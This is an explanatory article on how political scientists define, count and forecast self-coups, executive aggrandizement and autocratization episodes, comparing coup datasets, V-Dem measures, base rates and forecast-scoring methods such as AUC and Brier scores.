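# Forecasting Self-Coups and Executive Aggrandizement

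## Coups, self-coups and gradual power grabs, and how forecasts are scored

In a self-coup, or *autogolpe*, a leader who already holds office rapidly and illegally seizes extra power, usually from the legislature and the courts. In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader gains power more slowly by weakening the checks on the office one at a time, mostly by legal means. In an ordinary coup, by contrast, soldiers or other insiders try to remove the leader, as General Augusto Pinochet did to Salvador Allende in Chile in 1973.

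Scholars broadly agree on what an ordinary coup is and have counted coups for decades. They agree much less about power grabs by sitting leaders, and many coup datasets leave these out. Some researchers expect advanced AI to help sitting leaders seize more power, because they would depend less on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. If these researchers are right, forecasts based on past attempts to remove leaders will miss a growing share of the risk.

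### Why a coup dataset leaves out the sitting leader

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared the definitions in 14 earlier studies and settled on three tests for a coup attempt. The perpetrators must be trying to unseat the sitting chief executive. They must be soldiers or other members of the state elite, which rules out rebels, crowds and foreign armies acting on their own. The attempt must be illegal and overt, though it need not be violent. It succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days.

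A president who sends troops to close parliament may act illegally, openly and with the army's help, but this does not count as a coup because nobody is trying to unseat the president. Powell and Thyne applied this rule strictly. In 1962 Khaled el-Azm became premier of Syria by a vote of confidence and tried to take powers beyond the constitution. They did not count his attempt because "the efforts came from the leader himself", and they excluded 52 similar events. The rule also applies when someone other than the leader acts. In December 1964 military leaders in South Vietnam dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested politicians, but this was not a coup because they left the president in place.

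Powell and Thyne deliberately chose this definition to keep the category clean, and they sent readers interested in seizures of power by executives to another dataset, Polity IV. They have kept the definition since. On August 29, 2026, they provisionally added a coup attempt in Niger under the same wording and promised to record its outcome within a week.

Coup data omit overt power grabs by leaders but may include a few others mislabeled as coups. The coding appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, which rechecks the Powell and Thyne list for autocracies, excludes events that targeted only a nominal executive, and notes that the real leader sometimes uses the army to remove such a figurehead while purging rivals. It also marks attempts as "staged" when the only evidence comes from the leader and opponents accuse the leader of having arranged them.

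### What to call a leader's power grab

Marsteintredet and Malamud (2019), in *Coup with Adjectives*, describe the self-coup as a coup with a different victim, the congress or the judiciary. The perpetrator still belongs to the state and the act is still illegal. The standard example is Peru in 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori moved against congress and the constitution. The self-coup is close to the original meaning of "coup". In the seventeenth century, the word meant a prince's illegal act against other parts of society, supposedly to restore order. The modern sense came later, once people distinguished the ruler from the state.

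Scholars disagree about how much a leader must do for it to count as a self-coup. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, requires a freely elected executive to suspend the constitution outright and all at once. John Chin and Joe Wright, who compile a coup dataset called Colpus, use a wider definition in a December 2024 article for Asia Times. They count any concrete illegal action a leader takes against others in the regime to gain power or stay longer in office. They include Donald Trump's pressure on officials to overturn the 2020 US election result.

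The choice has large effects. By Chin and Wright's count only about one self-coup leader in five suspends or annuls the constitution, so Bermeo's wording would drop most of their cases. That is probably part of the reason why she saw self-coups nearly vanish after 2000 while Chin and Wright find more of them in the past decade than in any other since 1945. (Her count also stopped in 2013.)

Executive aggrandizement is Bermeo's own term. Its defining feature is that every change passes by some kind of vote, or by the legal decree of a freely elected official, so the leader can claim a democratic mandate for it. Her main example is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000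 sitting judges had lost their posts. Both changes were made legally, so someone tracking only illegal acts would have missed them.

Laebens (2023), in *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, defines executive aggrandizement more narrowly. Governments change their institutions all the time, often for good reasons, so she counts only cases in which an elected leader weakens both the executive's accountability to courts, the legislature and other state bodies and its accountability to voters and the opposition, at roughly the same time. The leader must do this without suspending democratic institutions altogether, which distinguishes aggrandizement from a self-coup. Laebens also separates the attempt from its result. Only a minority of the 26 cases she identified between 1989 and 2019 ended in democratic breakdown through the leader's takeover, and in most the leader was eventually forced out. The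 probability that a leader will attempt aggrandizement is therefore quite different from the probability that democracy will break down.

The umbrella term is incumbent takeover, which Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, use for any expansion of power driven by the leader, fast or slow, in democracies and autocracies. Their examples include Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Xi Jinping in China. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, uses the term only for incremental, quasi-legal steps and says that self-coups overlap with it. The broader sense is more useful for forecasting because a leader may begin with legal steps and turn to illegal ones later.

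Lührmann and Lindberg (2018), in *Keeping the Democratic Façade*, define autocratization as a substantial decline, in practice, of the core institutions that electoral democracy requires. The term applies whoever causes the decline, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether the country starts as a democracy or an autocracy. For example, Omar al-Bashir's 1989 military coup turned Sudan from an electoral autocracy into a closed dictatorship, which counts as autocratization even though a sitting leader did not cause it. Democratic breakdown is a narrower term for the point at which a democracy becomes an autocracy.

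Four cases show how the terms overlap.

| Case | Coup | Self-coup | Executive aggrandizement | Incumbent takeover | Autocratization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 1989 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Peru, 1992 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Turkey under Erdoğan | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China under Xi | No | No | No (Xi did not win a democratic election) | Yes | Only if the decline is large enough |

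Whether a hard case counts as a self-coup or as aggrandizement usually depends on its legality. In Ecuador, President Rafael Correa persuaded a newly elected constitutional assembly to force the sitting Congress into permanent recess and take over its work. Fujimori had also got rid of a troublesome legislature, but Correa had first won 82% support in a referendum on holding the assembly, and Bermeo classifies his case as aggrandizement. In Bolivia, Evo Morales escaped his term limit in 2017 with the approval of the courts, and Chin and Wright left the event out of their self-coup list because the procedure was constitutional. A leader who controls the courts can therefore change how a power grab is classified.

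Self-coup attempts and declines in democracy can also occur separately. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024 and had to back down within hours. That was a self-coup attempt regardless of how the country's democracy score changed afterwards.

### The V-Dem scores

Many forecasts take their targets from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Its Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) runs from 0 to 1 and covers the quality of elections, individual rights, and freedom of expression, the media and association. The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) uses the same scale and adds civil liberties, the rule of law, and legislative and judicial checks on the executive. Regimes of the World (RoW) sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies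 and liberal democracies. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025.

The choice of index matters when forecasting power grabs by leaders, because a leader can attack the legislature and courts while elections continue normally. Nord and colleagues report that in the United States, the score for legislative constraints on the executive lost a third of its value in 2025 while the electoral components stayed stable, and the country was no longer classed as a liberal democracy. A forecaster who watched only the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) would have seen little of this decline.

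V-Dem updates its data every year and recalculates the whole dataset each time, including scores for earlier years. A country's score for 2015 may therefore differ between releases. Anyone who uses these scores to settle a forecast has to name the release, or data vintage, in advance.

### Building a forecast of a rare event

A forecast needs a target, which is the event whose probability it estimates, and a horizon, which is the period in which the event must occur. "Democracy in this country is at risk" specifies neither. V-Dem's *V-Forecast*, a set of published risk estimates for 2022 and 2023, has as its target a fall of at least one Regimes of the World (RoW) class from one year to the next, with a horizon of two years.

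This target includes changes regardless of who causes them. A military coup that turns an electoral autocracy into a closed one counts. So does an elected president's gradual dismantling of the courts, but only if it pushes the country over a class boundary. The model's record therefore cannot show how well it would predict incumbent takeovers alone.

The base rate is how often the target occurs across all cases. For V-Forecast it is about 4%, though in single years it has ranged from 1.4% to 10%. A forecaster who knew nothing else could give every country a 4% chance and would not be far wrong on average. To improve on that, the model has to distinguish higher-risk countries from lower-risk ones. V-Dem gave it over 400 variables, including economic and population data, armed conflicts and Powell and Thyne's coup list, all lagged by a year. V-Dem then averaged the estimates of three machine-learning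 models.

A model with that many inputs can fit past data by chance, so it has to be tested on cases outside its training data. V-Dem trained its models on the years 1970 to 2009, gave them the data for 2010, and had them estimate the risks for 2011 and 2012. It then repeatedly added a year to the training data and ran the test again. This out-of-sample test is fairly demanding because it uses only earlier years to predict later ones. However, the inputs came from version 12 of the V-Dem dataset, and a forecaster in 2011 would have had to use an earlier version. If later revisions improved the data, the test slightly overstates how accurate the models would have been at the time.

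### Scoring it

Suppose 7 of 170 countries suffer the event within the horizon, a base rate of 4.1%. A model flags 20 countries as high-risk and catches 5 of the 7. Its precision, the share of flagged countries in which the event happened, is 5 of 20, or 25%. Its recall, the share of events it caught, is 5 of 7, or 71%. One more hit or miss would move recall by 14 percentage points, which is a good reason to distrust small differences between models over a year or two.

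Plain accuracy is useless here. The model classifies 153 countries correctly (5 hits and 148 correct all-clears), for an accuracy of 90%, but a model that never flags any country would get 163 right and score 96%.

Precision and recall also depend on where the modeller draws the line between high and low risk. Two summary scores avoid this by combining results from every possible cutoff. AUC-ROC is the area under the curve of recall against the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-event countries that the model flags. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen country with the event has a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen country without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC-PR is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and guessing gives roughly the base rate.

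AUC-PR is the more informative of the two when events are rare. In the example, the model raises 15 false alarms among the 163 countries without the event. That rate of only 9% looks excellent on a ROC curve, yet three out of four alarms are false. If 85 of the 170 countries suffered the event and the model kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would rise from 25% to about 89%. The point on the ROC curve would not move, because neither axis depends on how rare the event is.

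In V-Dem's tests, its model scored 0.85 on AUC-ROC and 0.45 on AUC-PR. A forecast that gives every country the base rate would score 0.50 and 0.04. The model therefore ranks countries far better than chance. But AUC-PR is precision averaged over the levels of recall, so a score of 0.45 means that users who act on the model's warnings should expect many false alarms.

Both measures look only at the ranking. They cannot show whether a stated risk of 25% really comes true a quarter of the time. The Brier score can help with that. It is the average squared gap between the probability $p_i$ given to each country and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

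$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. If the model gives the 20 flagged countries 25% each and the other 150 countries 1.3% each, its Brier score is 0.034. If it gave the flagged countries 90% each instead, the ranking and both AUC scores would be the same, but the Brier score would rise to 0.083. A forecast that gives all 170 countries the base rate of 4.1% scores 0.039. The overconfident model therefore does worse than the base-rate forecast, and the well-calibrated one does only about 15% better. Brier scores for rare events are nearly always small, so they mean little unless compared with the base-rate forecast's score.

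## Datasets that record self-coups and incumbent takeovers

To estimate how often leaders attempt self-coups, a forecaster needs a list of past attempts. Researchers have compiled several lists of power grabs by leaders, with totals ranging from 83 to 495. The totals differ mostly because researchers disagree about what counts as a power grab.

### The main lists

Goldsmith comes closest to counting self-coups in the usual sense. He combined eight existing datasets with his own research and found 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. He counts a power grab only if it is sudden and illegal and the leader plays a direct part. He lists another 90 incidents, 38% of all those in his data, as candidates because they did not fully meet his criteria. He also records the perpetrators, targets, methods and "flashpoint" date of each event.

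Baturo and Tolstrup count many more events because their definition is broader. They used eleven datasets and their own coding to list 495 takeovers by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. An event qualifies if a ruling executive "significantly reduces the formal and/or informal constraints" on his or her power, whether or not it is illegal. They include autocracies partly because a long takeover often changes the type of regime, as Hugo Chávez's did in Venezuela. A study of democracies alone would have to drop such a leader partway through.

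*Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, focuses on how long leaders stay in office rather than how much power they have. Zhu counts 83 "autocoups" in 63 countries between 1945 and 2023, in which a leader stayed in office beyond the original limit, or tried to, by breaking or getting around the constitution. Zhu argues that an ordinary coup shortens a leader's time in office, so its counterpart should lengthen it. Zhu also argues that leaders have little reason to gather power only to pass it on to a successor, and that time in office is easier to measure than power.

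Zhu's autocoups therefore differ from self-coups. They include formally legal maneuvers, such as Vladimir Putin becoming prime minister in 2008 while his ally Dmitry Medvedev served as president. They exclude cases in which a leader weakened the courts or the legislature but did not try to overstay. This restriction removes most of the 279 cases in Baturo and Tolstrup's data. Zhu kept 50 of them and added 33 from other sources.

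The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, records ordinary coups and self-coups in one dataset. The February 2026 version has 1,161 events since 1945: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never got as far as an attempt. To qualify, an event must be organized, use illegal or irregular means and pose a credible threat to people with real control over national policy. Those people may be legislators or judges, so a leader's attack on another branch of government can count. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) explains that the project labels a qualifying event an "auto-coup" if the chief executive illegally assumes extraordinary powers, takes over the powers of another branch or makes that branch powerless. The project's headline totals include auto-coups, so anyone who wants only those events has to filter the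 file.

Colpus also covers the period since the Second World War. *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) divides coups into those that change the ruling coalition and those that only replace the leader. Neither type describes a leader who stays in office and attacks other institutions. Chin and Wright count self-coups under a separate definition, which requires an illegal act but not a suspended constitution.

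The Historical Regimes Data are organized by regime rather than by event. They give the start and end dates of about 2,000 regimes since 1789 and classify how each one ended, with self-coups as one category. This makes them useful for studying the causes of regime change and incumbent takeovers together, as *Regime Transitions Revisited* (Djuve 2021) does, and at least one forecasting model uses them. But they include a self-coup only if it ended the regime, so they omit failed attempts.

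### Why an event is on one list and not another

The table applies the rules to four well-known events. "Named" means the researchers cite the event or leader as a case. "Fits" means the event meets their published rule.

| Event | Goldsmith | Baturo and Tolstrup | Cline Center | Chin and Wright | Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1992: Fujimori closes Congress | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Named, but only from 1993 |
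| China, 2018: Xi removes the presidential term limit | Does not fit | Named | Does not fit | Does not fit | Named |
| United States, 2020–21: Trump tries to overturn his election defeat | Arguable | After the period | Named | Named | Named |
| South Korea, 2024: Yoon declares martial law | After the period | After the period | Fits | Named | After the period |

Powell and Thyne would exclude all four, since nobody was trying to unseat the leader.

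Researchers who require an illegal act leave out Xi's case because China changed its constitution by the official procedure. Zhu gives less weight to formal legality than to whether leaders get around limits on their own time in office, which Xi plainly did.

Speed matters most for leaders like Viktor Orbán in Hungary, one of Baturo and Tolstrup's examples. Goldsmith's rule excludes him because he worked gradually and mostly through legislation, and Zhu's excludes him because he had no term limit to break. A forecaster who used either list would find no event for him, even though he is one of the most discussed cases of democratic decline in recent decades.

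Researchers also differ on whether an attempt has to succeed to be counted. Baturo and Tolstrup's wording requires that the leader actually reduce the constraints on his or her power. Yoon backed down within hours, so his attempt would probably not qualify even if their data extended to 2024. Zhu and the Cline Center include failed attempts and label them as failed.

The totals depend heavily on how a dataset treats autocracies. Only 30 of Zhu's 83 cases took place in democracies, so limiting the list to democracies would remove almost two-thirds of it. Bermeo, whose definition covers only freely elected leaders, counts five executive coups in the 1990s, while Goldsmith's average across his whole period is about two self-coups a year, or twenty a decade.

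Even when researchers agree on the leader, they may disagree on the date. Zhu counts Fujimori's actions of 1992 as an autocoup only from 1993, when a new constitution allowed him to run again. A model trained on Zhu's date would treat the closing of Congress as a warning sign, though most people would call it the self-coup itself. The gap is wider for Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus. Bermeo dates his executive coup to 1995, while Zhu's account of how he extended his rule centers on 2004, when a constitutional amendment removed the two-term limit.

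Labels can also change as evidence comes in. Two days after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, the Cline Center issued only a provisional statement, because it was unclear whether anyone had organized the attack in advance and whether the attackers wanted to change who governed or merely to disrupt Congress. By the end of January, the Center had decided that the attack met all its criteria for an attempted coup. It added the auto-coup label in December 2022, citing credible new evidence that Trump had been actively involved in trying to displace Congress's authority. A forecasting question that relied on the auto-coup label could have resolved differently in 2021 than in 2023.

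### Base rates

The cases for an annual base rate are country-years, each of which is one country observed for one year. Zhu's statistical analysis covers 9,434 country-years between 1945 and 2018, or about 127 countries a year. Goldsmith's period contains roughly 10,000 country-years on a similar basis. A reasonable guess for Baturo and Tolstrup is 11,500, with about 9,600 from 1945 onwards and the rest from 27 earlier years with around 70 independent states in each.

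| What is counted | Events | Country-years | Annual base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu: autocoup attempts, 1945–2018 | 78 | 9,434 | 0.8% |
| Goldsmith: confirmed self-coups | 147 | 10,000 | 1.5% |
| Goldsmith: self-coups and candidates | 237 | 10,000 | 2.4% |
| Baturo and Tolstrup: leaders with a takeover | 279 | 11,500 | 2.4% |
| Baturo and Tolstrup: all takeover events | 495 | 11,500 | 4.3% |

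The highest rate is about five times the lowest. With 170 countries, Zhu's figure implies one or two attempts a year, Goldsmith's two or three, and Baturo and Tolstrup's about seven. The assumed number of country-years affects the rate much less than the choice of dataset. If Goldsmith's period contained 12,000 country-years instead of 10,000, his rate would fall only from 1.5% to 1.2%.

Goldsmith's 1.5% is the best starting point for the question "Will this country's leader carry out a self-coup next year?" For the broader question of whether a new takeover will begin, the number of leaders in Baturo and Tolstrup's data is a better guide than the number of events, because one leader can account for several events. In Haiti, for example, François Duvalier amended the constitution in 1961 to permit his immediate re-election and declared himself president for life in 1964. Counting both steps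 as separate takeovers would overstate how often new takeovers begin.

These are averages over long periods in which the risk changed. Zhu estimates that the odds of an autocoup were 55% lower during the Cold War than in other years, with other factors held constant. If that is right, the average for the whole period understates today's risk.

The rate of attempts varies even more by type of regime than by dataset. Zhu's data contain 26 attempts in 1,308 country-years of personalist dictatorship, in which one person dominates the state, or 2.0% a year. The rate is 1.6% in presidential democracies and 0.8% in autocracies run by a dominant party. Parliamentary democracies had one attempt in 2,368 country-years, or 0.04%. Zhu attributes this low rate to parliament's power to dismiss a prime minister, who often has little direct control over the army. That is plausible, but the definition of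 an autocoup also lowers the rate, because many prime ministers face no term limit and can stay in power for decades without carrying one out.

### Success rates and consequences

By Zhu's count, 64 of the 83 autocoup attempts (77%) succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. The Cline Center's totals for coups in general are similar, with 472 of the 880 that got past the planning stage (54%) succeeding. Zhu suggests that autocoups succeed more often because sitting leaders already control state resources, have influence over the courts and security services, and can take their time. They can also often make the change look legal, which makes it harder to organize resistance.

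Success varied with the method. Leaders who tried to make themselves eligible for re-election succeeded in 26 of 37 cases. All ten who removed term limits succeeded, as did all eight who delayed or canceled elections. The three who refused to accept an election defeat all failed. Since some of the most blatant methods worked every time, Zhu concludes that a leader's control over the army, courts and legislature matters more than how badly the leader violates the constitution.

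The 77% figure is probably too high as an estimate of a leader's chances of success. Some categories, such as "removing term limits", describe a finished act, so failed attempts may be recorded in a different category or not at all. Leaders who quietly test support for another term and then give up are unlikely to appear. The coding is also inconsistent in places. Zhu describes Sukarno's attempt to become president for life of Indonesia in 1963 as a failure, yet records all seven "leader for life" cases as successes. Because many of these leaders worked through legislatures, courts or referendums, the figure is weak evidence about the chances of a leader who sends troops to close parliament.

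Failed attempts can end in a coup against the leader. President Mamadou Tandja of Niger tried in 2009 to change the constitution so that he could serve a third term, and the army overthrew him in 2010. In Honduras, soldiers removed President Manuel Zelaya in 2009 after he sought to change the constitution to allow immediate re-election. An ordinary coup dataset would record the soldiers' actions but not the leader's earlier move. Anyone forecasting coups therefore has a reason to track power grabs by leaders as well.

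Zhu examined the consequences for democracy by comparing countries with their own past on Polity V, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). Scores fell after both autocoups and ordinary coups. They typically returned to their earlier level within two years after ordinary coups, but stayed down after autocoups. Part of this difference may come from the measure itself, because Polity V scores how a country chooses its executive and how tightly other institutions constrain that executive. A leader who abolishes a term limit changes those things directly.

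Zhu expected leaders who extended their rule through an autocoup to last longer than those who came to power in a coup, but found no statistically significant difference after excluding leaders who lasted less than 180 days. Regime type was the better predictor. Leaders of military and personalist regimes were more likely to lose power than leaders of dominant-party regimes.

Goldsmith found that after a self-coup, more international economic aid tended to go with a lower probability that the country would hold competitive elections. He did not find this pattern after ordinary coups. He presents the result as an illustration of how researchers can use the data. It does not show that aid kept these leaders in power, since donors may give more to countries whose prospects for elections are already poor.

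### What a model can learn from a list of events

Event lists are useful mainly because they give dates. Researchers who know the day a leader closed parliament can look at protests, court rulings or military appointments in the weeks before. They can also write a forecasting question with a clear deadline. That is much harder for a takeover that unfolds over a decade.

The main weakness is the small number of cases. Zhu estimates from 78 attempts that, other things equal, the odds of an autocoup are 4.9 times as high in a presidential democracy as in a dominant-party regime, but the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 12. Using a logistic regression that corrects for rare-event bias changed the estimate only from 5.0 to 4.9, and the correction cannot make up for missing cases. For instance, with only two attempts under military regimes, the analysis cannot establish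 whether those regimes are safer. A model with V-Dem's 400 or more variables would have at least five inputs for every event.

Small samples also make it easy to misuse a model's probabilities. Zhu's model gives a "prototypical" presidential democracy a 4.7% chance of an autocoup attempt each year, almost three times the observed rate of 1.6% for presidential democracies. This is probably partly because the prototype has the average democracy score of all regimes, while real presidential democracies usually score higher and so face less risk. The 4.7% figure is useful for comparing regime types, but it would be a poor forecast for a typical presidential democracy.

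Pooling different kinds of events gives a model more cases, but the events may have different causes. Chin, Carter and Wright found that poverty, a well-established predictor of coups, predicts only the coups that change the ruling coalition. Similarly, the conditions that lead a president to close parliament may differ from those that lead one to seek a third term. Modeling these events separately would leave even fewer examples of each.

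The Cline Center's dataset grew from 975 events in December 2022 to 1,161 in February 2026. Most of the additions came from existing sources rather than new coups, including 66 events that Powell and Thyne had considered and discarded, and 47 from Colpus. Modellers can name the version they used and check whether their results hold with and without doubtful cases, such as Goldsmith's 90 candidates.

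Years in which a list shows no event pose a harder problem. Under Goldsmith's rule, Orbán's gradual takeover in Hungary would count as a series of years without an event, and a model trained on that list would learn to associate the conditions behind the takeover with low risk.

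## V-Dem's autocratization episodes as something to forecast

V-Dem's Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT) dataset gives start and end dates for every substantial decline or improvement in a country's level of democracy since 1900, including slow declines. Hungary's current episode of autocratization, for example, began in 2010, when Orbán's party took office, and was still going on at the end of 2025.

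V-Dem does not record who caused a decline, however, so a forecaster interested in power grabs by leaders has to add that information.

### The rules for a decline

Maerz, Edgell and colleagues (2024), in *Episodes of regime transformation*, set out the rules, which rely on the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI). An episode starts with a fall of at least 0.01 in one year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches at least 0.10. It ends when one of these things happens:

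- The EDI goes five years without another fall of at least 0.01.
- The EDI rises by at least 0.03 in a single year.
- The EDI rises by at least 0.10 in total over five years.

Under the *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook* (Edgell, Maerz and colleagues 2020), a transition to democracy also ends an episode. The official end year is the last year in which the score fell by at least 0.01, which may be several years before anyone can tell that the decline has stopped.

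An invented country shows how this works.

| Year | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDI | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The episode runs from 2011 to 2014. At the end of 2013 the total fall was 0.06, so there was no episode in the data. The 2014 score brought the total fall to 0.11, and V-Dem would then have dated the start of the episode to 2011. The rise of 0.04 in 2017 showed that the episode had ended in 2014.

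Maerz and colleagues chose the thresholds by checking the resulting episodes against case histories. The high threshold of 0.10 is meant to screen out measurement noise, but some still gets through because the code in V-Dem's *R/get_eps.R* applies the rules to V-Dem's best estimates and ignores their uncertainty. According to V-Dem's release statement for version 16 of its data, the United States' EDI fell from 0.84 in 2024 to 0.74 in 2025, with a plausible range for 2025 of 0.69 to 0.79. Small revisions can therefore add a country to the list of autocratizers or remove it. Sierra Leone and Sudan, which have been close to the thresholds for years, dropped off the list in 2026.

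The current release, ERT 16.0, uses version 16 of the V-Dem scores and runs to 2025. Nord and colleagues mention "a couple of smaller methodological adjustments" in this release but do not describe them. A country may therefore have joined or left the list because of new scores, revised old scores or changed rules. Earlier releases are still in the code repository, V-Dem's *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT)*, so a user can run the old code on the new scores to find out which of these caused the change.

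### How episodes turn out

An episode of decline that begins in a democracy has four possible outcomes. Maerz and colleagues counted 96 such episodes between 1900 and 2019.

| Outcome | What happens | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic breakdown | The country becomes a closed autocracy, or an electoral autocracy that holds a national election or lasts five years | 65 |
| Preempted breakdown | The country becomes an electoral autocracy but returns to democracy before meeting either condition | 5 |
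| Averted regression | The country stays a democracy and its score turns back up | 14 |
| Diminished democracy | The country stays a democracy but settles at a lower level for five years | 0 |
| Unknown | The episode was unfinished, or the data broke off | 12 |

If the country was already an autocracy, V-Dem records the outcome of a finished episode as "regressed autocracy". Another 157 episodes began that way.

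Of the 84 democracies whose outcome is known, 65 (77%) broke down. This figure covers only democracies whose decline turned out to be large, because a country whose score falls by 0.06 and then recovers never enters the dataset. It is therefore not the chance that a democracy will break down once its score starts to slip.

Breakdown is often temporary. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts an episode as reversed if it is followed within five years by a rise of at least 0.10 on the EDI. Between 1900 and 2022, 98 of 204 finished episodes (48%) were reversed. Since the mid-1990s, 32 of 46 (70%) have been. In 44 of the 98 reversals the country had started as a democracy, and in 39 of those democracy broke down before it recovered. Nearly all of them became democracies again.

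The 70% figure is probably too optimistic for today's cases. It leaves out 40 episodes that were still unfinished in 2022, and declines that reverse quickly are more likely to have finished. If none of the 40 were ever reversed, the share would be 32 of 86, or 37%. The historical figure also includes many declines that have little in common with an elected leader's slow takeover. Several European countries count as reversals because they regained democracy after the German occupation. Five of the episodes took place in Argentina between 1930 and 1974, and all five involved military coups.

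Some reversals are also shallow or short-lived. Benin's score has risen since 2021, but the country remains an electoral autocracy. Zambia became a democracy again in 2022 after a change of government, then returned to electoral autocracy in 2025.

### The count for 2025

By the ERT rules, 44 countries were autocratizing in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005 and a peak of 50 in 2021. Nord and colleagues report that 28 of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and that democracy has since broken down in 15 of those 28 (54%), including Georgia and Mexico. Eight of the 13 that are still democracies joined the list only this year or last. The other 16 countries were already autocracies when their decline began, and six of them have gone from electoral to closed autocracy.

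The 54% is not comparable to the historical 77% as an estimate of the chance of breakdown. It could be too low, since some of the 13 surviving democracies may still break down. But it could also be too high, because a country that recovers leaves the list, while one like Hungary, an electoral autocracy since 2018, can stay on it for years after its democracy has broken down.

Ten countries joined the list in 2026, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Italy and Slovakia, and eleven left. Nord and colleagues see real improvement in four of the eleven: Gabon, Lebanon, Mauritius and South Korea. Most of the others stabilized at a lower level of democracy. Russia and Turkey left the list earlier because their governments had finished building stable autocracies. A forecaster who treats the end of an episode as a recovery will therefore get some of the worst cases wrong.

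### Building a forecasting target

Predicting the onset of autocratization means predicting the first year of an episode. The data have one row per country per year, and a modeller has to make five decisions to turn them into a forecasting target.

The modeller first chooses the countries at risk, which are democracies for executive aggrandizement and both democracies and autocracies for incumbent takeovers in general. The modeller excludes autocracies with an EDI below 0.10 because their scores cannot fall by 0.10.

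The label for a country-year is 1 if an episode starts in that year and 0 otherwise. The tables in *Democracy Report 2026* are misleading here because they list the year before the first fall as the "episode start". They give 2023 for the United States, so the onset is 2024, the year before Donald Trump returned to office.

The modeller then drops the later years of each episode. Hungary, for example, could not begin to autocratize in 2015 because it was already doing so, and keeping that year as a 0 would repeat the mistake that event lists lead to. But V-Dem's code gives the year before the onset the same marker as the episode itself, so a modeller who deletes every marked row will lose the year just before each decline, which is the most useful one for prediction. In the invented country above, the right choice is to keep 2010 and 2011 and drop 2012 to 2014.

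The fourth decision is the horizon. Longer horizons give the model more positive cases. If the annual risk is 3%, the risk is about 6% over two years and 14% over five. Very short horizons are also best avoided because V-Dem's experts score election-specific indicators, such as fraud, only in election years. The 2025 scores for the United States therefore still reflect the 2024 election on those indicators, which limits how far the EDI could fall. If a leader starts rigging the electoral system just after an election, that part of the score may not change until the next one.

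Finally, the labels for recent years are incomplete, because some declines have begun but have not yet reached 0.10 and are still labelled as zeros. Croatia and Cambodia first appeared as autocratizers in 2026, though V-Dem dates their declines from 2013 and 2016. V-Dem can also revise the start dates of episodes already on the list. One remedy is to leave the last few years out of training and testing. In a live forecast, the release used to settle the question affects which declines count. An onset in 2027 could not appear before the data for that year come out in 2028, and a slow decline might not qualify until 2030 or later, so a question settled in 2028 would count mainly the fast declines.

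V-Dem marks the outcome of unfinished episodes as uncertain, so a modeller forecasting breakdown should not count them as survivals. Survival analysis can handle these episodes because it uses the fact that a democracy has lasted, say, four years into its decline without assuming anything about the fifth.

V-Dem also publishes a watchlist of countries close to the threshold. Four of the ten new autocratizers of 2026 were on the previous year's watchlist: Madagascar, Slovakia, Slovenia and Togo. Most of their decline had already happened by then, so this is only a modest forecasting success. A model that predicts which countries V-Dem will newly classify as autocratizers next year can score well by finding countries whose scores have already fallen by 0.08. Predicting a decline before it starts is much harder, so a published accuracy figure means little unless the modeller says which task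 was tested.

### Onset, breakdown or a change of class

The same V-Dem data support three main targets.

| Target | Countries at risk | Approximate base rate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset of an episode | Countries not already in one | 3% a year | Labels can arrive years late |
| Breakdown after onset | Democracies in an episode | 77% of finished episodes | Few cases, many involving coups |
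| Fall of at least one Regimes of the World (RoW) class | All except closed autocracies | 4% over two years | Small changes near a boundary count, large ones elsewhere do not |

The 3% is a rough estimate. Nord and colleagues cite a count by Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, of 105 autocratization episodes in the past 25 years, or 4.2 a year. In a typical year, about 30 of the 179 countries are already in an episode, which leaves about 149 that could enter one, so the rate is about 2.8% a year.

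Hungary shows how the targets differ. Its only onset was in 2010, when it was a liberal democracy. It has since fallen two RoW classes, reaching electoral autocracy in 2018. In a model of class changes, most of the years in between would count as uneventful, and so would the years after 2018 unless Hungary stopped holding multiparty elections.

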